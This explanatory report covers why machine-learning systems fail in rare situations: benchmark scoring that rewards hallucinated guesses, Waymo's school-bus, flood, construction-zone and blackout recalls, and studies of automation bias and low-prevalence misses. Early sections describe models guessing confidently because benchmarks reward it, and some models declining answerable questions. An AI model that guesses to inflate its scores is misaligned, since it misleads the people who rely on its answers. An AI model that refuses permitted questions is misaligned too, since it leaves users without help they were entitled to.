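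The proof assumes that the training data contain no errors, that there is only one way to write each fact, and that each question comes up as often in use as in training. The remaining term, δ, is the difference between how often the model and its training text produce the answers that the model rates as fairly probable. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would make no errors but would usually have a large δ, so the theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable. The theorem applies to models fresh from pretraining, before developers train them further to be helpful and truthful. *Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier version of this framework defined truth only by the training text. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement that Wikipedia lacks.

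The later training could teach models to decline to answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage this. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else, including "I don't know", scores 0, a guess with probability p of being right scores p on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for declining. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes the same criticism of four widely used tests. Developers who use such scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to choose the one that guesses.

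Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in each question that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen confidence threshold. Answering then beats declining only when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > t$$

When t is 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. On average, a model gains 0.2 points by answering if it is 80% sure and loses 0.2 if it is 70% sure.

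Better benchmark scoring might not be enough, because it would not change how people rate answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how developers also train models on those ratings, which often favor confident answers over hedged ones.

### How often models decline

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the argument published in Nature, put 4,326 factual questions to four leading models without mentioning any scoring rule. They also tried a simple check in which the model answers twice, compares the two answers and declines if they disagree. The scores that Kalai and colleagues report imply these approximate percentages:

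| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Declined, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer about half of the questions it didn't get right, compared with one in seven for GPT-5 and about one in thirty for Gemini 3 Pro. Claude ranks last on accuracy, but it would rank second if a point were deducted for each wrong answer. Its record suggests that benchmarks don't force developers to produce a model that nearly always guesses. The check cut GPT-5's wrong answers by two thirds but lowered its accuracy by seven points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check.

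When the questions stated a penalty, the models declined more often as it rose, but still not often enough. With penalties of three and nine points, all four scored worse than a program that declined every question, which would have scored zero.

A newer model did no better on a different test. The website Live in the Future reports that in April 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy yet on the company's knowledge benchmark, 57%, but a hallucination rate of nearly nine in ten. That rate covers only the questions the model failed to answer correctly, so it answered a little under 40% of the whole test wrongly. The more recent GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 may behave differently.

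Models can also decline for the wrong reasons. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested how 12 versions of small open models respond to stated scoring rules. Under a rule that made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence, the models declined 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average to 91%. Yet with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have gone up. The models apparently responded to the wording and ignored the stakes. When forced to answer, they got 35% to 61% of questions right, so the line also suppressed many right answers.

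Moon also tried applying the threshold from outside. Each model judged in a fresh conversation whether its own answer was right, and Moon used checked answers to convert these judgements into probabilities. At a 50% threshold, this method worked better than the "I abstain" line when the checked answers came from the same mix of questions as the test. It did worse than the line at a 75% threshold when the checked answers came from one trivia collection and the test questions from another. Calibration is learned from data, so a distribution shift can make it less accurate.

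Changing the reward during training looks more promising than stating a rule afterwards. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for "I don't know" and found that it directly controlled the balance between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This supports the claim that incentives shape guessing, even though incentives stated only in the question had little effect on Moon's small models.

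### The cost of deferral

If a handover costs h and an error costs S, and confidence is well calibrated, the best policy is to answer only when

$$p > 1 - \frac{h}{S}$$

C. K. Chow published a rule of this kind in 1970. If a person's time costs $20 a case and an error costs $1,000, the threshold is 98%, and system B should decide its 900 confident cases alone. If an error costs $20,000, the threshold is 99.9%, and B should hand every case to a person, even though it discriminates well.

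Raising the threshold lets fewer failures through but produces more needless requests for help. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a 50-question test in which an instruction to abstain stopped GPT-4o from answering questions it should have declined, but the model also declined 10% of the answerable ones. Moon cites a more extreme case, in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions under a threshold of only 10%.

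The trade-off gets worse as the dangerous cases get rarer. In the earlier example, hospitals read a million scans a year, 10,000 of them from the new clinic. A detector that flagged 95% of the new clinic's scans and 5% of the familiar ones would flag 9,500 scans correctly and 49,500 needlessly. If a second reading of every flagged scan prevented all the blunders among them, it would save about $1 million a year, so it would be worth the money only if each reading cost less than about $17. If just 100 of the million scans were unfamiliar, the same detector would raise more than 500 false alarms for each correct one.

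Handing a case over also takes time, and someone has to be free to receive it. Koopman estimates that a remote assistant may need tens of seconds or longer to understand what is happening around a driverless car. A few assistants can serve many cars if the requests arrive separately, but during an event such as the San Francisco blackout, many cars can need help at once.

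## What have driverless cars shown about rare situations?

Driverless taxis are among the few machine-learning systems whose mistakes leave a detailed public record. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel in more than a dozen American cities. When Waymo decides that its software has a safety defect, it files a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, and describes the fault and the repair. Few of these recalls require a trip to a garage, because Waymo owns the whole fleet and can send it new software or bar it from certain roads.

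### An update that sent cars past school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing or its stop arm, a small stop sign that swings out from the bus's side, is extended. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street on the bus's right. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and drove down the whole left side past the stop arm.

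NHTSA learned of this from the news and opened an investigation, PE25013, on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week by then, so the agency thought similar incidents had very probably happened already.

Waymo's cars had also been illegally passing school buses in Austin, Texas. The Atlanta case prompted the Austin school district (Austin ISD) to look through recordings from the cameras on its buses. In FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, a district police officer said that none of the bus drivers had reported a problem. *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter the district sent to Waymo that November, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* describes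 one in which the car stopped for a student crossing in front of it, then accelerated before the student was off the road.

On 10 December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles and explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars have features that stop them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. In August, the company had released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. With this method, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path. The features had not caused this behaviour before the August release.

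The defect came from two parts of the software working badly together. It shows how an update can undermine earlier evidence of safety. Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, but none of those miles could have revealed a fault that the August software introduced. The case is a much weaker example of a gap in the training data, because Waymo's explanation doesn't suggest that the data lacked school buses.

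Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, wrote and tested a fix, and installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions connected with the defect. On 24 November the head of NHTSA's defects office asked in an email whether Waymo would file a recall for the fix and whether it would keep its cars off the road at school pick-up times, as Austin had requested (Topka 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo filed the recall, but a school official said it refused to stop driving at those times (Fox Business, *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*).

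### After the repair

Five of Austin's 19 violations came after Waymo reassured the district in a letter of 5 November. The new software had only begun to reach the cars that day, so these five are weak evidence about whether it worked. A violation on 1 December is harder to excuse. Fox Business reports that students were boarding when the car passed, and that the bus had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute. By mid-January the district's total was 24, according to School Transportation News.

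The district also tried to help train the cars. In December, Waymo collected data on the district's buses, apparently to improve how the cars recognised and responded to the buses' signals. WIRED's *A School District Tried to Help Train Waymos* reports that the problem persisted into January. Travis Pickford, the district's assistant police chief, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "The Waymos were not learning".

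This is weak evidence that more data doesn't help. Only a few weeks had passed, and software trained on the new recordings may not have reached the cars. The recordings also addressed a different fault from the one in the recall. Waymo told The Independent that the recordings covered "various light patterns and conditions", which should help a car see that a bus's signals are on, but the cars in the recall had already seen the bus and were waiting for it.

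In the best-documented case from January, a person made the mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened an investigation of the Austin incidents on 23 January. Its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on one of them. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car stopped when it met a bus that was picking up students from the other side of the road. The car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to *remote assistance*, a service whose staff advise driverless cars from a distance without steering them. An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

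The car had done well up to that point. It was standing still, which was correct, and it passed a doubtful case to a person. The person's answer turned a right action into a wrong one. Chow's rule for when to hand over a case treats the handover as a fixed cost and leaves no room for this. More training data could have prevented the violation only by making the car confident enough not to ask. (Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop, so the assistant was not alone in misjudging it.)

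One type of violation therefore had at least two causes, the August software and a wrong answer from an assistant. The car's question to the assistant suggests a third, that the car had trouble reading the lights. Koopman's distinction between short and long lists of surprises applies here, because fixing one cause leaves the others. Someone who counted "passing a school bus" as a single kind of surprise would have expected the November fix to end the violations.

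### What the counts leave out

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to find out whether Waymo's repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA said it did so because most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the repair. A query is not a finding of fault. Waymo responded that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo had earlier told The Independent that it had seen "material improvement" in its performance.

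Both sides could be right. The August software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair was complete, and NHTSA then had almost a year to collect reports. If it collected 40 reports from the first period and 60 from the second, most of the incidents would have come after the repair, yet the rate would have fallen from about 4.4 a week to 1.2. The fleet was also growing, so the rate per car would have fallen further. NHTSA has not published the real numbers, which could equally show no improvement. Its statement does establish that the cars still passed buses after the repair.

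The rate per mile is easier to estimate, but it isn't very informative, because most miles don't involve a stopped school bus. Waymo's 12 citations date from 25 September to 14 November. At two million miles a week, that is about one citation per 1.2 million miles, which an ordinary driver would take around a century to cover. If the cars met 1,200 stopped buses in that time, they were cited at one in 100, which would be alarming. If they met 120,000, they were cited at one in 10,000, which might compare well with human drivers.

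In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for this missing number, the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Without that number, people outside the company can't calculate the chance of a blunder per encounter. They also can't assume the list of incidents is complete. Austin's violations came to light because its buses had cameras and someone reviewed the video. A city without cameras might have had just as many violations and reported none. For the same reason, Waymo's lack of citations since March is encouraging but not conclusive, especially as the period includes the summer holidays.

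### Flooded roads and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed and drove in. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, Waymo said its cars tended to slow but not stop for such water on faster roads.

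The car noticed the hazard but responded too weakly, so a detector for unfamiliar inputs would not have helped. As an interim remedy, Waymo began the same day to keep its cars away from places and weather in which they might meet a flooded high-speed road. This reduces expected loss by lowering N, the number of times the cars face the situation, and leaves q, the chance of a blunder when they do, unchanged. It works only as well as the forecasts and maps it relies on. Waymo was still developing a final remedy in May and appears not to have introduced one by the end of November.

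Closed freeway lanes have been a harder problem to fix. In six incidents on 11 and 19 April, Waymo cars passed signs closing a ramp and entered planned construction zones in Phoenix. The company restricted freeway driving until it had changed its operations. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The second possible fault resembles the school-bus defect, in which a sensible aim also took priority over a more important one.

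Waymo halted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. This time there was a final remedy, software installed in June that was better at recognising construction zones, gave them priority over other freeway hazards, and slowed the car if it might be inside one. The company also made remote assistants better able to help a car that had entered one. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

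The incidents resumed in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the documents for a new recall list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Another car tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic on a freeway, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. A spokesman told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026) that the incursions into construction zones were an "imminent hazard to public safety" and had recurred despite corrections made after May.

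Waymo then took its cars off freeways throughout the country. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas. The new recall, 26E086, covers 4,488 vehicles. For now its remedy is the same as May's, to stay off freeways, while Waymo works on a lasting one. The company told Claims Journal (*Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026) that the incidents arose in unusual circumstances and caused no collisions or injuries. It also says that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but that comparison doesn't show whether this repair held.

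The June repair didn't solve the whole problem, but it may have fixed what it was meant to fix. The first incidents in Phoenix and the Bay Area differed from each other, and the autumn ones may have had other causes. Road crews close lanes with many different arrangements of signs, cones, barriers and parked trucks, so road work is a plausible place to find Koopman's long list.

The two recalls list 24 closed-lane incidents, and 15 of these happened on three days: five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. Every car runs much the same software, so when one misreads a closure, the next is likely to misread it too. The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, so correlated failures like these undermine it. A hundred cars that pass safely through the same well-marked closure are closer to one successful test than to a hundred.

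On the same day as the new freeway recall, Waymo filed another about people who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal reports that in the collision that prompted it, a car had been following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked the car's view of the officer. A human driver would assume that the officer was still there. Cummings had argued that learned systems lack such expectations about what they can't see. The collision fits that argument, but one case can't show how general the weakness is. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

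### The San Francisco blackout

The largest of these failures involved a situation that the cars could usually handle. On the afternoon of 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out the traffic lights there. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city. They treat a dark traffic light as human drivers should, as a four-way stop where vehicles take turns. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* quotes a statement in which Waymo said its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

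Sometimes, however, a car asked a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. This would be a sensible precaution on an ordinary day. Waymo explained that with so many signals out at once, the requests spiked and formed a backlog, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Videos showed them stopped at intersections with their hazard lights blinking. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that San Francisco's mayor heard they were blocking some emergency vehicles and called Waymo's chief executive to have them taken off the streets. The company suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next day.

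Remote assistance works only if the car recognises that it needs help, its request gets through, a person is free to answer before the delay does harm, and the answer is correct. In Austin on the morning of 12 January, only the answer was wrong. In San Francisco the main problem was the queue of requests, and poor connectivity may have made it worse. A Waymo spokesperson told LightSource that the outage's effect on local connectivity had delayed some confirmations.

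A company that assumes requests for help are independent can badly underestimate such a queue. Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs help 1% of the time, so that on average ten need it at once. If their needs are independent, the chance that more than 30 need help at a given moment is below one in ten million, and 30 assistants would seem to be plenty. But this calculation doesn't apply during a blackout, which gives hundreds of cars the same reason to request help.

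Once requests outrun the staff, the backlog grows until enough cars are stuck that the remaining ones ask no faster than the assistants can answer. Let N be the number of cars, r the number of requests an hour from each car that is still moving, and μ the number of requests that all the assistants together can answer in an hour. The number of waiting cars, B, then settles where

$$r\,(N - B) = \mu \quad\Rightarrow\quad B = N - \frac{\mu}{r}$$

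If μ/r is larger than N, no lasting backlog forms. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 cars each ask for help once every five hours and the assistants can answer 300 requests an hour. The cars make 200 requests an hour, so the assistants keep up. If an outage triples the rate to 0.6 requests per car per hour, the backlog settles at 500 cars, half the fleet, and each waits an hour and 40 minutes for an answer. If poor connections also halve the speed at which assistants work, the backlog settles at 750 cars.

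Delays on real streets can be worse than in this model, because a waiting car may block one that is ready to move. Smith, who has worked on the standards for automated driving, noticed this in the pictures from San Francisco. To clear such a jam, the company may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if its system handles each car separately. Smith also suggested that the industry is poor at sorting and assigning requests when they exceed its capacity, so delays can grow beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause.

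A fallback that is safe for one car can be dangerous when many cars use it at once. One taxi that stops at a junction to wait for advice is a nuisance, but other drivers will go around it. If hundreds stop, they can close the streets to ambulances. In the formula for expected loss, S, the loss from each failure, then rises with the number of cars that fail together. Waymo classes its system as one that can reach a safe state without a person's help, but Smith questions whether stopping in a lane of traffic should count as a fallback. Smith suggests that a car that merely pauses in an active lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs in a lower class.

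Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problems during the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" by the company, not a fault in the cars' software. That seems right about the backlog of requests, although the software determined when the cars sent them. The 7,000 crossings partly support his view, because they show that the cars could handle dark signals. But that figure counts only successes, and Waymo did not say how many times a car got stuck.

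Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, told Axios, "This is not an edge case," because California often loses power. It may still have been one by Koopman's definition, because the service had never encountered so many dark signals, even though its cars had encountered individual ones before.

Waymo attributed part of the problem to its own growth. It had set up the confirmation checks in its early days, according to LexisNexis, and said it was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. It also announced an update that would give cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce requests, but it also removes some of the checks the company once thought prudent.

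An earthquake would be a harder test of a robotaxi service than a power cut, because it could damage roads and phone networks at the same time, and many more ambulances and fire engines would need clear streets. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake. Ordinary driving would not provide that proof, however many miles the cars covered, so he wants Waymo to hold mock disaster drills at its test sites and invite city officials to take part.

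## Why do people trust automated systems too much?

Waymo's remote assistants know when a car needs help because the car sends them a question. Most people who work with automated systems get no such prompt. When software wrongly marks a scan as healthy, nothing alerts the radiologist to the mistake, so c, the chance that someone catches a blunder in time, depends on how carefully the radiologist looks.

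Psychologists describe two ways people stop looking carefully. *Automation complacency* means monitoring a system less because it usually works. *Automation bias* means following a system's advice, or assuming nothing is wrong because it gives no warning, instead of checking for oneself. A pilot who stops glancing at the fuel gauge because the computer has always tracked the fuel is complacent. A pilot who shuts down an engine because the computer reports a fire, without looking at the temperature gauge, shows automation bias.

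In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research on both problems and explained them as effects of attention. They found that complacency occurs when people have several things to do at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. People then have to neglect something, and the obvious choice is the task the machine is already doing, especially if it has run for a long time without a fault. People may also assume, often correctly, that the computer knows better than they do, and then doubt a gauge that disagrees with it.

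### Watching a machine that works

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people ran a simulated flight on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine watched for malfunctions, some of which it missed. For some people, the share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed constant, at either a low or a high level. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at noticing malfunctions it had missed.

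When monitoring was their only task, people noticed the failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine was steady. So they could see the failures well enough, but in the full simulation their attention was on the steering and the fuel.

The steady condition included routines that consistently performed poorly, so a good record can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps people see no reason to re-examine a machine whose performance stays the same for a while. A learned system that does consistently well on familiar cases is steady in this way until it meets an edge case.

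### Silence and bad advice

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who had a computer aid with people who had none. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, eighty students flew eight short simulated flights. They followed a moving target with a joystick and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. There were 100 such events.

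Half the students also had an aid that announced the events and recommended what to press. The experimenters told them that the aid could miss events or give wrong advice, but that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid missed six of the 100 events and gave wrong advice on another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for those without it. Psychologists call these omission errors. The aided students also made commission errors, following the aid's wrong advice an average of 3.92 times out of six even though the correct readings were on the screen. Only one of them never followed the wrong advice, and nearly a quarter followed it every time.

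| Average number of correct responses | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| 12 events on which the aid failed | 11.8 | 5.6 |
| All 100 events | 83.7 | 88.7 |

(The middle row follows from the other two by subtraction.) The abstract of the 1999 paper states that the unaided participants outperformed the others. They did so by a wide margin on the 12 events where the aid failed, but over all 100 events the aid raised the score by five points. Participants with the aid got about 11 more ordinary events right and about six fewer of the 12. The aid therefore helps overall if all mistakes are equally serious, but does more harm than good if a mistake on one of the 12 is more than about 1.8 times as serious as an ordinary one.

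The students relied too much on the aid even though they underestimated it. They guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Correcting someone's opinion of a system may therefore not change how they use it. Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, but this is a correlation, so that feeling may not have caused the errors.

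Adding a second person may not reduce these errors. Skitka's group tested 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in pairs, and found no significant difference between individuals and pairs in either kind of error. Across all conditions, they missed 31% of the unannounced events. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event less than 10% of the time, so the pairs should have done much better than individuals. But the second student in each pair also had arithmetic problems to solve, and each partner may have left the monitoring to the other. Of the instructions the researchers tried, only an explanation of the two kinds of error helped, and it reduced only commission errors.

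Aviation Today (2000) said the 1999 results should cause alarm about cockpit design. Results from students in a simple simulator are weak evidence about airline crews, but Skitka mentions a companion study in which automation bias also remained a problem for pairs of pilots.

### The robot in the smoke

The students knew in principle that their aid was fallible. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested what people do after watching a machine fail. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each participant to a conference room, and it guided half of the 26 people in the main experiment badly. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, a hidden researcher steered the robot, which could go into the wrong room first and drive in a circle twice.

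The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participants opened the door, they saw the robot pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in through, and all 26 followed its directions.

The whole project had 42 volunteers. In some trials, an experimenter told them that the robot had broken down. People questioned its directions only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency, and even then, some followed it towards a dark room with furniture in the way.

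Following the robot was less absurd than it sounds, because it did point to an exit, and a guide robot might plausibly be directing people to a safer one. The volunteers may also have assumed that a university experiment would not put them in danger. The researchers suspect that, under time pressure, the volunteers saw the robot as an authority figure. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did stop trusting a robot that had made mistakes, so their response to an error seems to depend on how much time they have to think about it.

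### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Professionals with years of training might be harder to mislead. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast images. Each mammogram came with a grade that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested, though the researchers had chosen it. The first ten grades were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the size of each group of radiologists.

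| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists in the last group had been practising for more than 15 years on average, but still got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. As the study went on, participants also spent less time on each image, which could be due to complacency or just practice.

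The gap between the last two columns overstates the harm from bad advice. Every image came with a suggestion, so the experiment didn't measure how the radiologists would have done alone. If they would have graded 65% correctly unaided, part of the gap comes from correct suggestions helping them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the figures describe a response to supposed algorithmic advice and can't be carried over directly to a working product. A real product would also, one hopes, be wrong less often than 12 times in 40. Radiologists would then have fewer wrong suggestions to follow, but also less reason to be on their guard, and the experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger.

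In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries of the brain, in 20 scans, once with AI marks and once without. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks and only 7 of 30 with them. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced ones it stayed at 19.

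So false marks alone change what less experienced readers report, and experience can protect against them completely, at least in three readers looking at ten scans each. The tasks differ, which may explain why this seems inconsistent with the mammogram results. An expert can check the marked spot on an artery and see that the vessel is normal, whereas grading a whole breast image is a matter of judgement, with nothing so definite to check. The aneurysm readers also rated their suspicion on a scale, and a higher rating need not lead to a wrong diagnosis.

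### Fluent answers

A language model's advice comes in sentences, often with reasons. People who can explain a drug interaction fluently and confidently in writing usually know about drug interactions, but a language model can write just as well even when its answer is only a guess. Readers who judge its answers by their fluency are using a shortcut, much like the network that relied on rulers.

*Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent wording makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly. In an experiment by Vafa and colleagues, people who saw a strong model succeed expected too much of it elsewhere. That experiment examined what people infer from correct answers, so it leaves the effect of wording open. Separating the effect of wording from the effect of seeing correct answers would require a trial that gave people the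 same wrong answer in confident and hesitant versions.

Estimates of automation bias also depend on how researchers count it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, pairs some breast images with a wrong risk estimate and a statement of the AI's interpretation. It counts a trainee's response as biased if the response matches the wrong suggestion. By itself, that count would include trainees who would have made the same mistake without advice, and there could be many of them on difficult images.

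### Rare targets

A machine's errors are also harder to catch when they are rare, even for someone who is trying hard. People miss a larger share of the targets they search for when those targets are rare. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, 2005) drew attention to this *low-prevalence effect*. Making targets rare can raise the share that people miss from 10% to 30% or 40%, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

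The usual explanation comes from signal detection theory. Suppose every image gives the searcher some level of suspicion, x. For images without a target, x varies around 0, and for images with one it varies around d′, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The searcher reports a target when x is above a threshold t. The distance d′ is the searcher's sensitivity, the ability to tell the two kinds of image apart, while t is the amount of evidence the searcher demands. If a share p of the images contain a target and all mistakes are equally bad, the threshold that gives the fewest mistakes is

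$$t = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

Suppose a searcher has a d′ of 3 and wants to be right as often as possible. When half the images contain a target, the best threshold is 1.5, and the searcher misses 7% of targets. When only 1% of images contain one, the best threshold rises to about 3.03, and the searcher misses 51%. In 10,000 images with 100 targets, the higher threshold produces 51 misses and 12 false alarms, while the lower one would produce only seven misses but 661 false alarms. But if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold for these images is 1.5 again.

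Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found the pattern this explanation predicts. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets didn't reliably change. The shift wasn't reliably smaller in professional searchers than in novices. The true effect is probably somewhat smaller than 1.8, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts, which suggests that studies with weak results went unpublished. The researchers also had usable data for fewer than half of the comparisons they wanted to include.

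People shifted more towards reporting no target when they were told after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing there. People who review a machine's output seldom get immediate feedback, so laboratory results may exaggerate the problem. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people even count more things as targets when real ones become scarce.

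However, the effect does appear in a hospital. WBUR (2011) describes an experiment in which Wolfe's team slipped test cases into the normal work of radiologists at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The radiologists knew about the experiment but not which scans were tests, and they learned right away that a case was a test only if they found cancer in it. They missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same 100 cases, half with cancer, in one sitting, they missed 12%. Wolfe warned against treating the 30% as the hospital's real error rate. The comparison between the two figures matters more, although reading 100 test cases in a row differs from a normal working day in more than how common cancer is.

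A heavy tail makes this worse, because each kind of target can be very rare even when targets as a whole are more common. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a luggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted the kinds that appeared more than 1% of the time in 92% of cases, but spotted the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time in only 27% of cases. They had also had fewer chances to learn what the rare items looked like. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, points out that about one mammogram in 100 or 200 shows cancer, while any particular sign of cancer can be ten times rarer. Similarly, if a machine errs once in 100 cases and in 50 different ways, each kind of error appears on average only once in 5,000 cases.

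As a machine improves, its errors become rarer targets for the people checking it. If errors fall from 1% of images to 0.5%, the ideal searcher in the example raises the threshold again and misses 60% of them instead of 51%. The number of missed errors per 10,000 images still falls from 51 to 30, but it would have fallen to 26 with an unchanged threshold. In the earlier hospital example, halving the system's blunders doubled the expected loss because the radiologists checked less carefully. Their checking had to decline much more steeply than the searcher's for that to happen, which would probably take complacency as well as rarity.

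### People who give up on the machine

People can also trust a machine too little. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls the rejection of a computer's information *algorithm aversion* and describes it as the opposite of automation bias.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this effect "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In their experiments, people chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, on questions such as how well business students would do. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't. This was true even of people who had seen the model beat the human forecaster.

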